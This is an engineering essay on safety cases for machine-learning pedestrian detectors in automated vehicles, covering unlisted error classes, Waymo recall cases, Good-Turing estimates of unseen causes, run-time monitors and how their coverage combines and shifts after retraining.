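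For the detector, a chain of arrows might run from rain to a wet road to glare to a missed pedestrian. An engineer who asks what else a wet road causes may think of skidding bicycles, and so of fallen cyclists. The model would also show that rain and fallen cyclists tend to occur together. If a tenth of all encounters happen in rain but half of those with fallen cyclists do, multiplying the frequency of rain by that of fallen cyclists gives only a fifth of the true frequency of fallen cyclists in rain.

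Building such a model takes a lot of work. An effect with three yes-or-no causes needs eight probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024, all taken from road data or somebody's judgement. Leaving out arrows reduces the work. Twelve yes-or-no variables need at most 96 probabilities if none has more than three direct causes, but 4,095 if any variable may depend on any other. But each missing arrow is a claim that one thing does not directly affect another, and developers have to defend that claim in the safety case. They also have to revise the model when the car moves to a new city.

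The model also cannot include a variable that nobody thought of. Zou and colleagues illustrate their method with hazard analysis and the derivation of safety requirements for automated driving. These examples make the method easier to understand, but they don't show how many missing classes it finds, which a developer would want to know when deciding whether to use it. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, analyse the causes of uncertainty in safety arguments for autonomous systems more broadly and propose several extensions to conventional practice. They claim only that these extensions, combined in one framework, "may go some way" towards reducing the gaps.

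### Defeaters

People who have worked on a list for two years find it hard to doubt. A reviewer can attach a node called a defeater to any part of a safety argument, to record a reason why a claim might not hold. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote a set of safety-argument templates for the British defence laboratory Dstl, distinguish two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that the claim is false, such as "the detector misses people lying in the road". An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the claim without showing it to be false, such as "everyone who drew up the list works on camera software".

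One source of doubt they list is an incomplete case, in which the developers have left certain hazards untreated. They also suggest writing a counter-case, an argument that the claim is wrong. For the detector, a small team could spend a week trying to show that the list omits a class large enough to exceed the limit by itself. Bloomfield and colleagues put their own templates through two "defeater workshops" with British defence staff and outside specialists from the United States and Germany.

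The developers can answer the rebutting defeater by adding a class and bounding it. The undercutting defeater is harder to answer. If they invite ten outsiders to extend the list and none finds anything new, the doubt shrinks, but nobody can say exactly how much. Bloomfield and colleagues call calculating confidence from such doubts "very much a research topic" and expect the judgement to be qualitative in many situations.

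In Assurance 2.0, which Chen and colleagues build on, developers must either answer a defeater or explicitly accept it as a residual risk. This rule keeps an awkward objection from disappearing between two versions of the document. Chen and colleagues still count confirmation bias and the practical handling of defeaters among the approach's unsolved problems. Their own scheme of development phases and six headings aims at a complete set of safety arguments, but it can include every heading and still miss an error class. They also regard the operational domain as too large to cover exhaustively.

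### Failures found on the road

Some classes are discovered only after release. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has reported several to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator. These concern the whole driving system rather than a single trained network, but an incomplete list of classes causes the same difficulty at either level.

American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars slowed or stopped for such a bus and then drove on too early. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) to NHTSA, the cars already had a feature to keep them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes calculated that the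 car was in the bus's way, and the car moved off. In one incident that NHTSA investigated, the car drove around the front of the bus, close to the students getting off, and then past the bus's stop arm.

Waymo's system had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, but those miles couldn't reveal a failure that began with the August release. Field monitoring picked up the first known event on 22 September, about a week after the release reached most of the fleet. Engineers identified the behaviour in October while analysing a rise in such events. Waymo knows of no collisions caused by the behaviour, but it does know of 12 resulting traffic citations between 25 September and 14 November.

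The fleet was driving about two million miles a week, so it received roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles. By the rule of three, random test driving with the new software would have needed about 3.6 million miles for a 95 per cent chance of at least one such event. Events without a citation would have turned up sooner. A directed test with parked school buses would have been far shorter, but someone would first have had to suspect that a change to the prediction software could affect a car that was already standing still.

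A safety case for the updated system needs a new class for cars that stop correctly and then set off too early. It also needs a claim that staying stopped for a school bus takes priority over getting out of its way, the priority that Waymo's remedy changed. Since the failure came from an update elsewhere in the software, the developers should repeat the test for this class whenever they change the prediction method.

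Even then, the class may not be closed. The NTSB, the American accident investigator, is examining school-bus incidents in Austin from January 2026, after Waymo had installed the remedy. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a query in November 2026 into whether the remedy was adequate, and that NHTSA said most of the incidents under review had happened after its installation. The regulator has yet to determine the causes. The remedy may not have fixed all of the original problem, or a different weakness may produce the same wrong move.

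NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 entries into motorway construction zones in April and May 2026. Six cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them. Seven in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed a lane, because the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the zone, or both. "Enters a construction zone" is too broad to be one class, because better recognition would not help a car that recognises the cones but drives between them to avoid something else.

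Waymo's remedy in June addressed both causes, made the cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone, and improved its advance information about planned closures. A safety case would have to bound each cause separately and show how often the slowing and the advance information work. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports 11 more closed-lane incidents in October and early November. California barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide while it worked on a lasting remedy. Closed lanes were a known hazard by then, so identifying the class had not been enough to control it.

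**Flooded roads.** On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Its sensors detected water that might be too deep to cross, but according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car slowed down but didn't stop. A list of perception errors would have missed this class because the perception was correct. Waymo responded the same day by excluding times and places where fast roads were more likely to be flooded. This changes the assumptions in the safety contract, not the guarantee, so the safety case has to show that weather controls and maps keep the cars away from such roads. The safety case may later replace that claim with one about stopping for water.

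### Estimating what nobody has seen

Failure records also contain some information about the causes that are still missing. If most recorded causes have turned up many times, new ones are probably rare. If many have turned up only once, there are probably more to come. The statistician I. J. Good published a formula for this in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing:

P(next failure has an unseen cause) ≈ N₁ / n

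Here n is the number of failures and N₁ is the number of causes seen exactly once. If the developers have recorded 2,000 failures of the detector and 12 causes appear only once, the estimate is 12/2,000, or 0.6 per cent.

To see why this works, imagine hiding one of the 2,000 failures and checking whether its cause appears among the other 1,999. It doesn't if the cause occurred only once, which is true of 12 of the failures. The chance that the next real failure has a cause not seen before should therefore be about 12 in 2,000.

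The estimate rests on a small count, so its sampling error is large. A common approximation for the standard error is √(N₁ + 2N₂) / n, where N₂ is the number of causes seen exactly twice. If N₂ is 6, the standard error is about 0.24 percentage points, and the upper 95 per cent limit is about 1.0 per cent. A count of zero wouldn't prove that the list is complete, because a cause behind 0.15 per cent of failures has a 5 per cent chance of not appearing in a sample of 2,000.

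The formula assumes that the failures are independent and come from the same conditions as the next failure. As in the directed tests, near-copies of one scene count only once, and failures found by deliberately searching for hard scenes don't belong in the sample. The school-bus recall shows that a software release can quickly change the conditions. Even a very low estimate for Waymo in July 2025 would not have accounted for a cause that arrived with the August software. After a release, developers therefore have to start a new count or argue that the mix of causes is unchanged.

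Analysts also have to notice the failures and sort them consistently. If an analyst files 8 of the 12 single cases under "poor light", a cause already on the list, N₁ drops from 12 to 4 and the estimate falls to 0.2 per cent, though nothing on the road has changed. Analysts therefore need to set the rule for dividing causes before they start counting.

With those conditions met, the developers can give the unseen causes a class of their own:

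λ_residual = λ₁(1 − c₁) + … + λₙ(1 − cₙ) + λᵤ

The last term, λᵤ, is the rate of failures with unseen causes. It has no factor for coverage because nobody can measure how well the radar comparison catches an error that nobody has described. Suppose the 2,000 failures are network errors, counted before any run-time check, in 10 million encounters. The network then fails 200 times per million encounters, and the upper limit of 1.0 per cent puts the unknown class at 2 per million. If the system is allowed 10 hazardous failures per million, that leaves 8 for all the listed classes together. A developer who assumed 90 per cent coverage for the unknown class would enter only 0.2 per million, with no evidence for the reduction.

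At 5 misses per million encounters, the fallen cyclists from the first example would have been missed about 50 times in those 10 million, so they would already be on the list. The unknown class covers rarer causes of failure. Salay and colleagues similarly set aside a share of the risk budget for unlisted combinations, but here the number comes from the failure record. The limit on λᵤ must hold along with the other bounds, so it also needs a share of the permitted 5 per cent chance of error.

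The estimate doesn't measure severity. If one in 1,000 listed failures leads to a crash, the 198 listed failures per million cause about 0.2 crashes. If half of the failures with unseen causes lead to a crash, the remaining 2 per million cause one crash, five times as many. A low speed limit is one of the few precautions that reduce the harm even when the cause is unknown.

### Can the list ever be good enough?

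Many safety engineers think a complete list is impossible in an open world, where new vehicles, clothes and road layouts keep appearing. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* gives this view a theoretical basis, using Dow's scale of uncertainty. At the lower levels, people know which outcomes are possible and are unsure only of their probabilities or of the evidence for them. At the fourth level, they do not know how the system and its surroundings are structured, so they can no longer produce reliable numbers. A missing error class seems to belong at this level, so on this view nobody can measure the quantity that the 0.6 per cent figure describes.

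The objection applies only partly to the Good-Turing estimate, which doesn't require a description of the unseen causes. It requires only that the next failure come from the same source as the last 2,000. The sceptics can reply that an open world doesn't guarantee this, and the August release supports their point.

The opposing view is that a safety case doesn't need a complete list if it bounds what remains and keeps reducing it. *Addressing uncertainty* comes close to this position when it recommends combining qualitative arguments with numerical evidence and refining the whole argument after deployment. The acceptance criterion is a failure rate, which a system can meet while some causes of failure are still unknown. Requiring a complete list would also rule out human drivers, because nobody has fully catalogued their mistakes.

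The second view is more convincing as a standard for safety cases, but it works only if the first occurrence of a new failure is survivable and somebody notices it. The school-bus failures met both conditions, since monitoring detected them early and nobody was hurt. The claim that risk falls over time has weaker support, because cars kept entering closed lanes after the June update. A developer who relies on that claim should therefore remeasure the rate of every listed class after each release, and decide in advance which results would require taking the cars off the road.

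## Why does one mitigation rarely suffice?

Once the developers have a rate for every error class, including an allowance for unseen causes, they can calculate what a single run-time measure would achieve. It often achieves less than they hoped, because a measure that catches nearly every error in one class may catch almost none in another.

If the classes don't overlap, the residual failure rate is the sum of λₖ(1 − cₖ) over all classes, where λₖ is the error rate of class k and cₖ is the measure's coverage of it. No term can be negative, so the residual rate is at least as large as the largest term. If the measure hardly covers one class, the residual rate therefore can't fall much below that class's error rate, however well the measure covers the others.

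In the invented example below, the detector misses 200 pedestrians per million demands, where a demand is an encounter in which the car has to react to someone. The system as a whole may miss at most 20. Missing a person in a single frame is usually harmless, so the table counts only dropouts at a dangerous moment, such as those that cancel a braking request. The percentages are the coverage of each class.

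| Error class | Misses before any check | Left by out-of-distribution detection | Left by a check of consistency over time | Left by comparison with radar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar inputs | 60 | 6 (90%) | 54 (10%) | 12 (80%) |
| Confident misses on familiar inputs | 25 | 23.75 (5%) | 23.75 (5%) | 3.75 (85%) |
| Single-frame dropouts | 100 | 90 (10%) | 2 (98%) | 10 (90%) |
| Degraded images | 15 | 6 (60%) | 12 (20%) | 4.5 (70%) |
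| Total | 200 | 125.75 | 91.75 | 30.25 |

None of the measures meets the target alone. Even if the developers improved the out-of-distribution detector to catch every unfamiliar input, dropout and degraded image, it would still leave 23.75 confident misses, which is more than the system may leave in total. The consistency check has the same lower limit.

Radar comes closer because it has no class with such poor coverage. To meet the target by improving radar in only one class, the developers would have to raise its coverage of unfamiliar inputs from 80 to about 97 per cent. Even perfect coverage of the dropouts, the largest class, would leave 20.25. The developers may not be able to add the measures together, since two of them may overlook the same pedestrians.

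### Unfamiliar pictures and unsure networks

Out-of-distribution detectors compare new pictures with the training pictures in different ways. One common type measures how far a new picture's features, the numbers in the network's hidden layers, are from those of the training pictures. Another type uses a second network to compress and rebuild each picture, and raises an alarm if the copy differs greatly from the original. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog crossing the road in front of a car whose network has no category for dogs.

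A woman in a grey coat at an ordinary crossing looks like thousands of people in the training pictures. If the network misses her anyway, a monitor that flags unusual pictures has nothing to detect. Ferreira and colleagues therefore want developers to judge such monitors by how many wrong outputs they catch, since a picture's familiarity doesn't reliably show whether it is dangerous.

These detectors may also fail to detect out-of-distribution inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) points out that many of them test whether a picture produces atypical features or an unconfident prediction, rather than whether it comes from outside the training data. A network that has learned only the features needed to tell pedestrians from cars may represent a fallen cyclist and a heap of rubbish similarly. The best distance measure also depends on the unfamiliar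 data, which developers don't have in advance.

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared such detectors across 56 trained models. The detectors had trouble telling unfamiliar pictures from familiar ones that the model had misclassified, with a score of about 68 per cent. This confusion can be useful, because a detector that mixes up the two will also flag some errors on familiar pictures. But the developers can't count on that without measuring it for their own network, since performance in the study depended strongly on how a model's training and the detection method interacted.

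A confidence estimate assesses the network's answer rather than the picture. The simplest uses the score the network attaches to each box. According to Ferreira and colleagues, the usual classification scores come from a normalisation step not designed to give meaningful probabilities, and they are often too high. A more careful method runs the network several times with random parts switched off and measures how much the answers vary.

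The best argument against needing several measures is that an accurate estimate of the network's uncertainty would, in principle, cover all four classes in the table. Ferreira and colleagues accept this in theory, but add that methods with provably accurate estimates take too long to run in a moving vehicle, and that the available approximations are either still too slow or too unreliable.

*Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) cites experiments in which networks often made wrong predictions with high confidence on data unlike their training data. It also cites a finding that different measures of uncertainty respond to different kinds of sensor degradation, so developers also need to measure the coverage of a confidence estimate separately for each class of insufficiency. When a detector misses a pedestrian, it may produce no bounding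 box and therefore no confidence score to check.

### Checks over time

Many plausibility checks test for consistency from one image to the next. In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) built one for a pedestrian detector in the driving simulator CARLA. It required anyone classified as a pedestrian within 30 metres ahead to keep a confidence score above 0.8 in at least 90 per cent of the images.

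The test covered 100 difficult scenarios with rain, fog, glare and partly hidden people. The detector failed to meet the safety requirement in 31 of them, and the check caught 29 of these failures. In one, a low sun dazzled the camera for about a second and a half, and the detector lost a nearby pedestrian for 12 frames. The check raised an alarm because someone it had been tracking had vanished without leaving the area. In the two failures it missed, the network had labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, with high confidence. The wrong label stayed the same over time, so the check found no inconsistency.

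Yang and Wang attribute these two cases to a gap in the specification, and propose a rule that forbids the label "statue" for a real pedestrian. The rule works in a simulator, where the software has a record of what each object is, but a car on the road would need another source of information to apply it, such as a second sensor. The overall figure of 94 per cent also depends on the choice of scenarios, because glare and partial obstruction tend to make a detector lose people who were visible a moment earlier. It is based on only 31 failures, so its lower 95 per cent confidence limit is about 81 per cent.

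*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) shows a similar limit in newer driving models, which write out their reasoning before they plan a path. A monitor raises an alarm if the reasoning and the path don't match. In five of 15 unsafe plans they did match, so even a perfect monitor of this kind could catch only ten. Versions that used a language model as the judge flagged between six and nine of those ten. One judge took a median of 3.75 seconds per plan, during which a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 52 metres. The paper notes that checking every plan may be unnecessary because successive plans overlap, but an alarm with that delay would still be of little use to someone 30 metres ahead.

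Researchers in robotics have met the same limit and now use different monitors for different failures. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) tests a robot on closing a box, and a check of consistency over time detects 99 per cent of its erratic failures. The system uses a second monitor, a model that interprets images, to detect failures in which a robot moves smoothly but makes no progress on its task. This model would be a poor replacement for the first check, because the versions tested wrongly flagged at least 93 per cent of successful runs when given a single image of the box task.

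### A second sensor

In the example, radar covers the confident misses well because it is independent of the camera, but a second sensor also has limits. Ferreira and colleagues consider comparisons with a second sensor very powerful for questions of geometry, such as whether a solid object is in a given place, but inadequate for questions of meaning. A simple laser signal can't distinguish a pedestrian from a moving vehicle, so it can't reveal that the network has confused them. Low objects may also be a problem, because the echo from a cyclist lying in the road could be faint enough for the software to discard as clutter.

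Some of the clearest published evidence on blind spots comes from tests of cars already on sale. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) drove three 2023 models at 40 kilometres an hour towards a dummy on a crossing at night, and varied the dummy's clothes. The table gives the average reduction in speed when the crossing was lit to the recommended level. A reduction of 100 per cent means the car stopped in time.

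| Clothing | Honda CR-V | Mazda CX-5 | Subaru Forester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 39% | 84% | 100% |
| White | 62% | 32% | 100% |
| Black with a reflective jacket | 0% | 62% | 100% |
| Black with reflective strips on the limbs | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The strips help human drivers to recognise a moving person, and road workers wear something similar, but the Honda and the Mazda didn't slow down for them at any level of street lighting. The Honda performed better when the dummy wore white clothes, but the Mazda performed worse. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the systems may have treated the strips as separate pieces instead of one human figure, though they say the cause is unclear. They tested only three car models, with a dummy, and didn't test for statistical significance.

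All three systems used cameras, and two also had radar. The study doesn't report which two, but two of the three cars failed with the strips, so at least one of the cars that failed had radar. A second sensor adds little coverage if, for example, the software brakes only when the camera has also recognised a person. The Subaru avoided the dummy in 52 of 53 trials, so developers can design systems without this blind spot.

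A standard test can easily miss such a weakness. *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), a summary from IIHS, the American insurers' institute where Kidd works, reports that the Honda had earned an "advanced" rating in the institute's usual night-time test, in which the dummy wears a black shirt and blue trousers. An average can also hide a weak class. IIHS reports that emergency braking for pedestrians reduces pedestrian crashes by 27 per cent overall but has a negligible effect on dark roads.

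Newer cars do better at night but still have the problem. AASHTO Journal's *AAA*, an article on tests by the American motoring organisation AAA, reports that the share of night-time collisions avoided rose from zero in 2019 to 60 per cent in 2025. In those tests, high-visibility clothing still improved avoidance in some cases and led to a complete loss of detection in others.

### Driving more slowly, or not at all

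A car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared after a one-second delay needs about 28 metres to stop from 50 kilometres an hour and about 13 metres from 30. At the lower speed, the shorter stopping distance gives the network roughly 35 more images in which to find the person.

A speed limit helps a lot with dropouts, because the network will probably find the person again in the next few pictures. It helps much less when the network misses a person in every picture, although the impact would be less severe. Speed limits therefore affect each class differently, just as detectors do. A ban on driving in bad weather is narrower still. In the example, a perfectly enforced ban would remove at most the 15 misses due to degraded images and leave the other 185.

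Developers can always make a mitigation stricter. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) describes the extreme case, a monitor so restrictive that it warns on every input, which makes the system safe but its performance bad. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes three figures that show this tradeoff: the safety the monitor adds, the hazard that remains despite it, and the availability the system loses. Reporting only the first can make almost any monitor look good.

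### What retraining does to coverage

A monitor can lose coverage even if nobody changes it. Safety engineers would like to calculate the accident rate by multiplying the rate at which the driving software gets into danger by 1 minus the monitor's coverage. Estimating these two factors separately takes far less testing than measuring accidents directly. If coverage stayed constant, a developer who improved the driving software would also only have to remeasure how often it gets into danger.

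Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, call this solution "illusory". They tested it in CARLA, a driving simulator. They trained a neural network to drive by trial and error and saved it at five stages, C1 to C5. A separate monitor, which used no machine learning, tracked objects ahead with lidar, a sensor that the driving network didn't have. It estimated their relative speed and applied the emergency brakes when the car got too close.

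The test routes started from 150 places in a simulated town, and each led through 15 others. The researchers combined every route with four levels of traffic and four settings of the simulator's random numbers, for 2,400 scenarios. Each version of the network first drove every scenario without the monitor until it crashed or arrived. The researchers then replayed each drive with the monitor, which could brake only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash. The monitor's coverage was the share of these crashes that it prevented.

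The network's own driving improved unevenly from C1 to C5. In default traffic, it crashed 0.95, 0.50, 0.66, 0.54 and 0.29 times per kilometre at the five successive stages. The monitor's coverage at those stages was 76, 76, 69, 72 and 57 per cent. The table compares C2 with C5, the two stages at which the network drove best.

| Traffic | Crashes per km without the monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with the monitor | Change with the monitor |
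|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 | 4% more |
| Twice as many pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 | 14% more |
| Twice as many vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 | 18% more |
| Twice as many of both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 | 14% more |

In all four kinds of traffic, the network by itself drove more safely at C5, but the car with the monitor crashed more often. The worst case was the traffic with twice as many vehicles, where the network alone had 26 per cent fewer crashes and the car with the monitor had 18 per cent more. Terrosi and colleagues explain that the network had learned to handle many of the situations in which the monitor used to step in, and that the situations it still got into were more often too hard for the monitor.

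Averaged over the four kinds of traffic, the car with C5 and the monitor crashed 0.174 times per kilometre. An engineer who kept the old coverage figure, measured at C2, would have predicted 0.107, which is 39 per cent too low.

The fall in coverage is much too large to be chance, but the 4 per cent difference in default traffic could be, since each figure is based on at most 600 crashes. The simulated car was immature and unrealistically dangerous, and Terrosi and colleagues don't propose to apply their numbers to real vehicles. They prove that the effect exists but leave open whether it is common or rare. The replay method also prevented the monitor from causing any crashes, as it can on a real road by braking needlessly.

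The four-class example shows how a better model can lead to a less safe system. Suppose the developers train the detector to give equal outputs for near-identical pictures. Dropouts fall from 100 to 40 per million, but the detector now misses some people in every picture whom it used to miss only occasionally, and confident misses rise from 25 to 30. Total errors fall from 200 to 145. With the consistency check as the only mitigation, however, the residual rate rises from 91.75 to 95.3, because the training removed errors that the check was already catching. The check's average coverage drops from 54 to 34 per cent, although its coverage of each class is unchanged.

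A monitor's coverage therefore depends on the particular mix of errors, so a figure from one version of a network doesn't carry over to the next. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers have to reassess the network and monitor together after every change to the network, which they admit is far more work than assessing each separately.

A class-by-class argument may save some of this work. If the coverage of each class is stable, the developers can measure the new class rates and put them into the formula. But retraining can also change the errors within a class. For example, the wheelchair users a retrained detector still misses may mostly be between parked vans, where radar also does badly. Terrosi and colleagues don't break their crashes down by cause, so we can't tell from their experiment how much of the lost coverage came from a shift between classes and how much from harder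 cases within them. Until someone has measured that, it seems safer to repeat the coverage tests on the new network's errors.

### A delay against false alarms

A measure that works well for one class of insufficiency can make another worse. The NTSB's report on a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, describes such a measure. On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division hit a woman at 39 mph (63 km/h) as she pushed a bicycle across the road.

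Uber's engineers worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason, so they added what they called action suppression. When the system detected an emergency that required hard braking, it held back the braking for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The human operator could take over during that second but got no alert when it began.

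| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected the woman, and the system classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | The classification changed repeatedly between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle |
| 1.5 | The system classified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It classified her as a bicycle in the car's path, recognised an emergency and began the one-second delay |
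| 0.2 | The delay ended, an alert sounded and the system planned to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator took hold of the steering wheel |

Each time the classification changed, the system discarded the woman's earlier positions, so it couldn't determine that she was walking across the road. It recognised the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact, and the delay took up one second of that, during which the car travelled about 19 metres.

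The delay was one of several causes. The system was also designed not to apply emergency braking when it could no longer prevent a collision, even if braking would have softened the impact. The operator had been looking down for most of the last six seconds, and her phone was streaming a television show. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity. It accepted that briefly suppressing a manoeuvre "may be reasonable from a technical perspective" in a system under development, where engineers expect false alarms, but judged that the delay, combined with not braking just to soften an impact, reduced safety.

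Uber had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have misread each other's signals, and the brakes had no rule for conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its system would have begun braking 1.4 seconds before impact, avoided the collision in 17 variations and cut the speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

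Uber's operating limits didn't prevent the crash either. The company allowed tests at up to 45 mph in most weather except heavy rain and snow, and did not restrict night driving. The crash happened on a dry road with street lighting, within all those limits.

In the residual-rate formula, a delay lowers cₖ for every class in which some alarms come late. Suppose radar catches the missed pedestrians as in the first table, but one in five of these alarms comes with less than a second to spare. A one-second delay turns those catches into failures, and the residual rate rises from 30.25 to 64.2 per million. The false-alarm figures would improve, so a team that looked only at them would think the delay had helped. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, recommends judging a monitor by its missed failures, false alarms, lead time and cost of intervention together, because accuracy alone doesn't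 show whether an alarm leaves time to act.

After the crash, Uber gradually removed the delay and allowed emergency braking to soften an impact. It also kept an object's earlier positions when that object's classification changed, and moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's braking system could stay on.

### When one measure is enough

Some functions are simple enough for a single safeguard. Ferreira and colleagues describe a mobile factory robot that must not collide with anyone. A laser measures the distance to the nearest obstacle, and the robot stops if that distance gets too close to its braking distance. It makes no difference whether the obstacle is a person, a pallet or a person in reflective clothing, so most of the classes of insufficiency in the pedestrian example don't apply. A car in a city can't use the same rule, because it would hardly be able to drive if it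 stopped for every object its sensors detected.

One measure may also be enough when a single class dominates. If the detector's errors per million demands were 190 dropouts, 2 unfamiliar inputs, 1 confident miss and 3 degraded images, the consistency check alone would leave about 9, well within the target of 20. The developers would still need evidence that the other three classes are small. Showing at 95 per cent confidence that their combined rate is below 10 per million would take about 300,000 random demands without any such error.

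A strict operating limit can have the same effect. Ferreira and colleagues say that checking the inputs works well when the operational design domain is clearly defined and the network is reliably free of errors inside it. Few camera-based detectors meet the second condition on a public road, but a vehicle can sometimes be safe without it. A truck that moves at 6 kilometres an hour in a fenced yard, and brakes at 2 metres per second squared half a second after its laser detects something, stops within about 1.5 metres. Its camera could then miss every pedestrian without making the truck dangerous, as long as the laser works and the truck keeps to its speed. The safety case would need evidence for both, and for whatever keeps the truck in the yard.

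## When can several run-time measures be credited together?

When a detector needs several run-time measures, its developers have to work out what share of the errors the measures catch between them. This share depends on how much the measures overlap.

Suppose the detector makes 100 errors of one class. One check catches 80 of them and another catches 70. If the 70 are all among the 80, the pair catches only 80. If the checks overlap as little as possible, the pair catches all 100. In general, the joint coverage Cₖ of several measures for class k lies between two limits:

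max(c₁ₖ, c₂ₖ, …) ≤ Cₖ ≤ min(1, c₁ₖ + c₂ₖ + …)

Here c₁ₖ is the coverage of measure 1 for the class, c₂ₖ that of measure 2, and so on. Together, the measures catch at least as much as the best single measure and at most the sum of their coverages, capped at 100 per cent. These limits hold however much the measures overlap, but they assume that any single alarm makes the car react and that adding a measure doesn't disturb the others.

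Engineers often want to multiply the miss rates to claim a figure between the limits, but this is valid only if the misses are independent within the class. The two checks miss 20 and 30 per cent of the errors, so if their misses are independent, together they miss 6 per cent and cover 94 per cent. Independence requires that the check that misses 30 per cent of all errors in the class also misses just 30 per cent of the errors that the other check has missed.

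Multiplying the overall miss rates of two checks can greatly understate how many errors both miss. Suppose half of a detector's errors happen in fog, and each check catches 90 per cent of the errors in clear weather but only 10 per cent of those in fog. Each check then misses half of all errors. Even if the checks are independent within each kind of weather, both miss 1 per cent of clear-weather errors and 81 per cent of fog errors, which averages 41 per cent, whereas multiplying the overall miss rates gives 25 per cent. Doing the calculation separately for each class of errors avoids this mistake, but only if the errors within each class are about equally hard to catch.

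### Dividing the classes between the measures

In the four-class example, the system may miss at most 20 pedestrians per million demands. The table shows how many misses remain when the three measures work together, under different assumptions about their overlap.

| Error class | Misses before any check | Best measure | Left if only the best measure counts | Left if the measures miss independently | Left if they overlap as little as possible |
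|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar inputs | 60 | Out-of-distribution detection | 6 | 1.08 | 0 |
| Confident misses on familiar inputs | 25 | Radar | 3.75 | 3.38 | 1.25 |
| Single-frame dropouts | 100 | Consistency check | 2 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Degraded images | 15 | Radar | 4.5 | 1.44 | 0 |
| Total | 200 | | 16.25 | 6.1 | 1.25 |

If the measures were independent, the residual rate would fall to 6.1 per million, but the developers don't need to claim this. Crediting only the best measure in each class gives 16.25 per million, which still meets the target. Adding the Good-Turing estimate of 1.2 per million for unseen causes brings the total to 17.45 per million.

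This result requires all three measures. Without the out-of-distribution detector, radar would be the best measure for unfamiliar inputs, and the total for the listed classes would rise to 22.25. Without the consistency check, the total would be 24.25. The measures work well together because they are effective against different insufficiencies, so the argument does not depend on how their misses are related.

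*From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) similarly argues that sensor redundancy is better judged by the failure conditions it covers than by the number of sensors, because cameras, lidar and radar each preserve a different part of the information the car needs. The paper adds that a car can keep a capability overall but lack it in one area around the vehicle. For example, a forward-facing radar adds no coverage for a cyclist approaching from the side.

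The margin in the example is thin. If the out-of-distribution detector catches 85 per cent of the unfamiliar inputs instead of 90, it misses 9 instead of 6, and the total with unseen causes rises to 20.45. The developers therefore need a lower confidence bound on each coverage they credit. They should decide which measure to credit in each class before the final test, because choosing whichever did best on a small sample tends to favour lucky results.

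The calculation would not hold if the car reacted only when two of the three measures raised an alarm. This voting rule suppresses many false alarms, but the car would also ignore a lone alarm from the only measure able to catch a certain class. Even if the measures missed independently, the vote would leave about 56 misses per million, and 23 of these would be confident misses, which usually only the radar detects. Developers who divide the classes between measures have to let each measure trigger a reaction on its own and accept its false alarms.

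### Two channels that fail together

Independence matters more when developers want several components to cover the same errors. They might install two complete detectors, each able to trigger the brakes, and argue that both will rarely miss the same person. Engineers call each such detector a channel. If the channels fail with probabilities p₁ and p₂, Gottschalk and colleagues give the probability that both fail as

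P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

The correlation ρ measures how strongly the failures go together. It is 0 if they are independent, and 1 if the channels always fail on the same inputs. When both channels have the same small failure probability p, the formula is approximately

P(both fail) ≈ p² + ρp

Suppose each of two channels misses one pedestrian in 1,000. If the failures were independent, both would miss the same person once in a million encounters. With a correlation of 0.6, both miss the same person about 6 times in 10,000, which is 600 times as often. When one channel misses someone, the other does too about 60 per cent of the time, so the second channel removes only about 40 per cent of the failures.

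Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to distinguish from zero in a small test, gives 11 joint failures per million instead of one. To get most of the benefit of independence, the developers need a correlation about as small as the failure probability.

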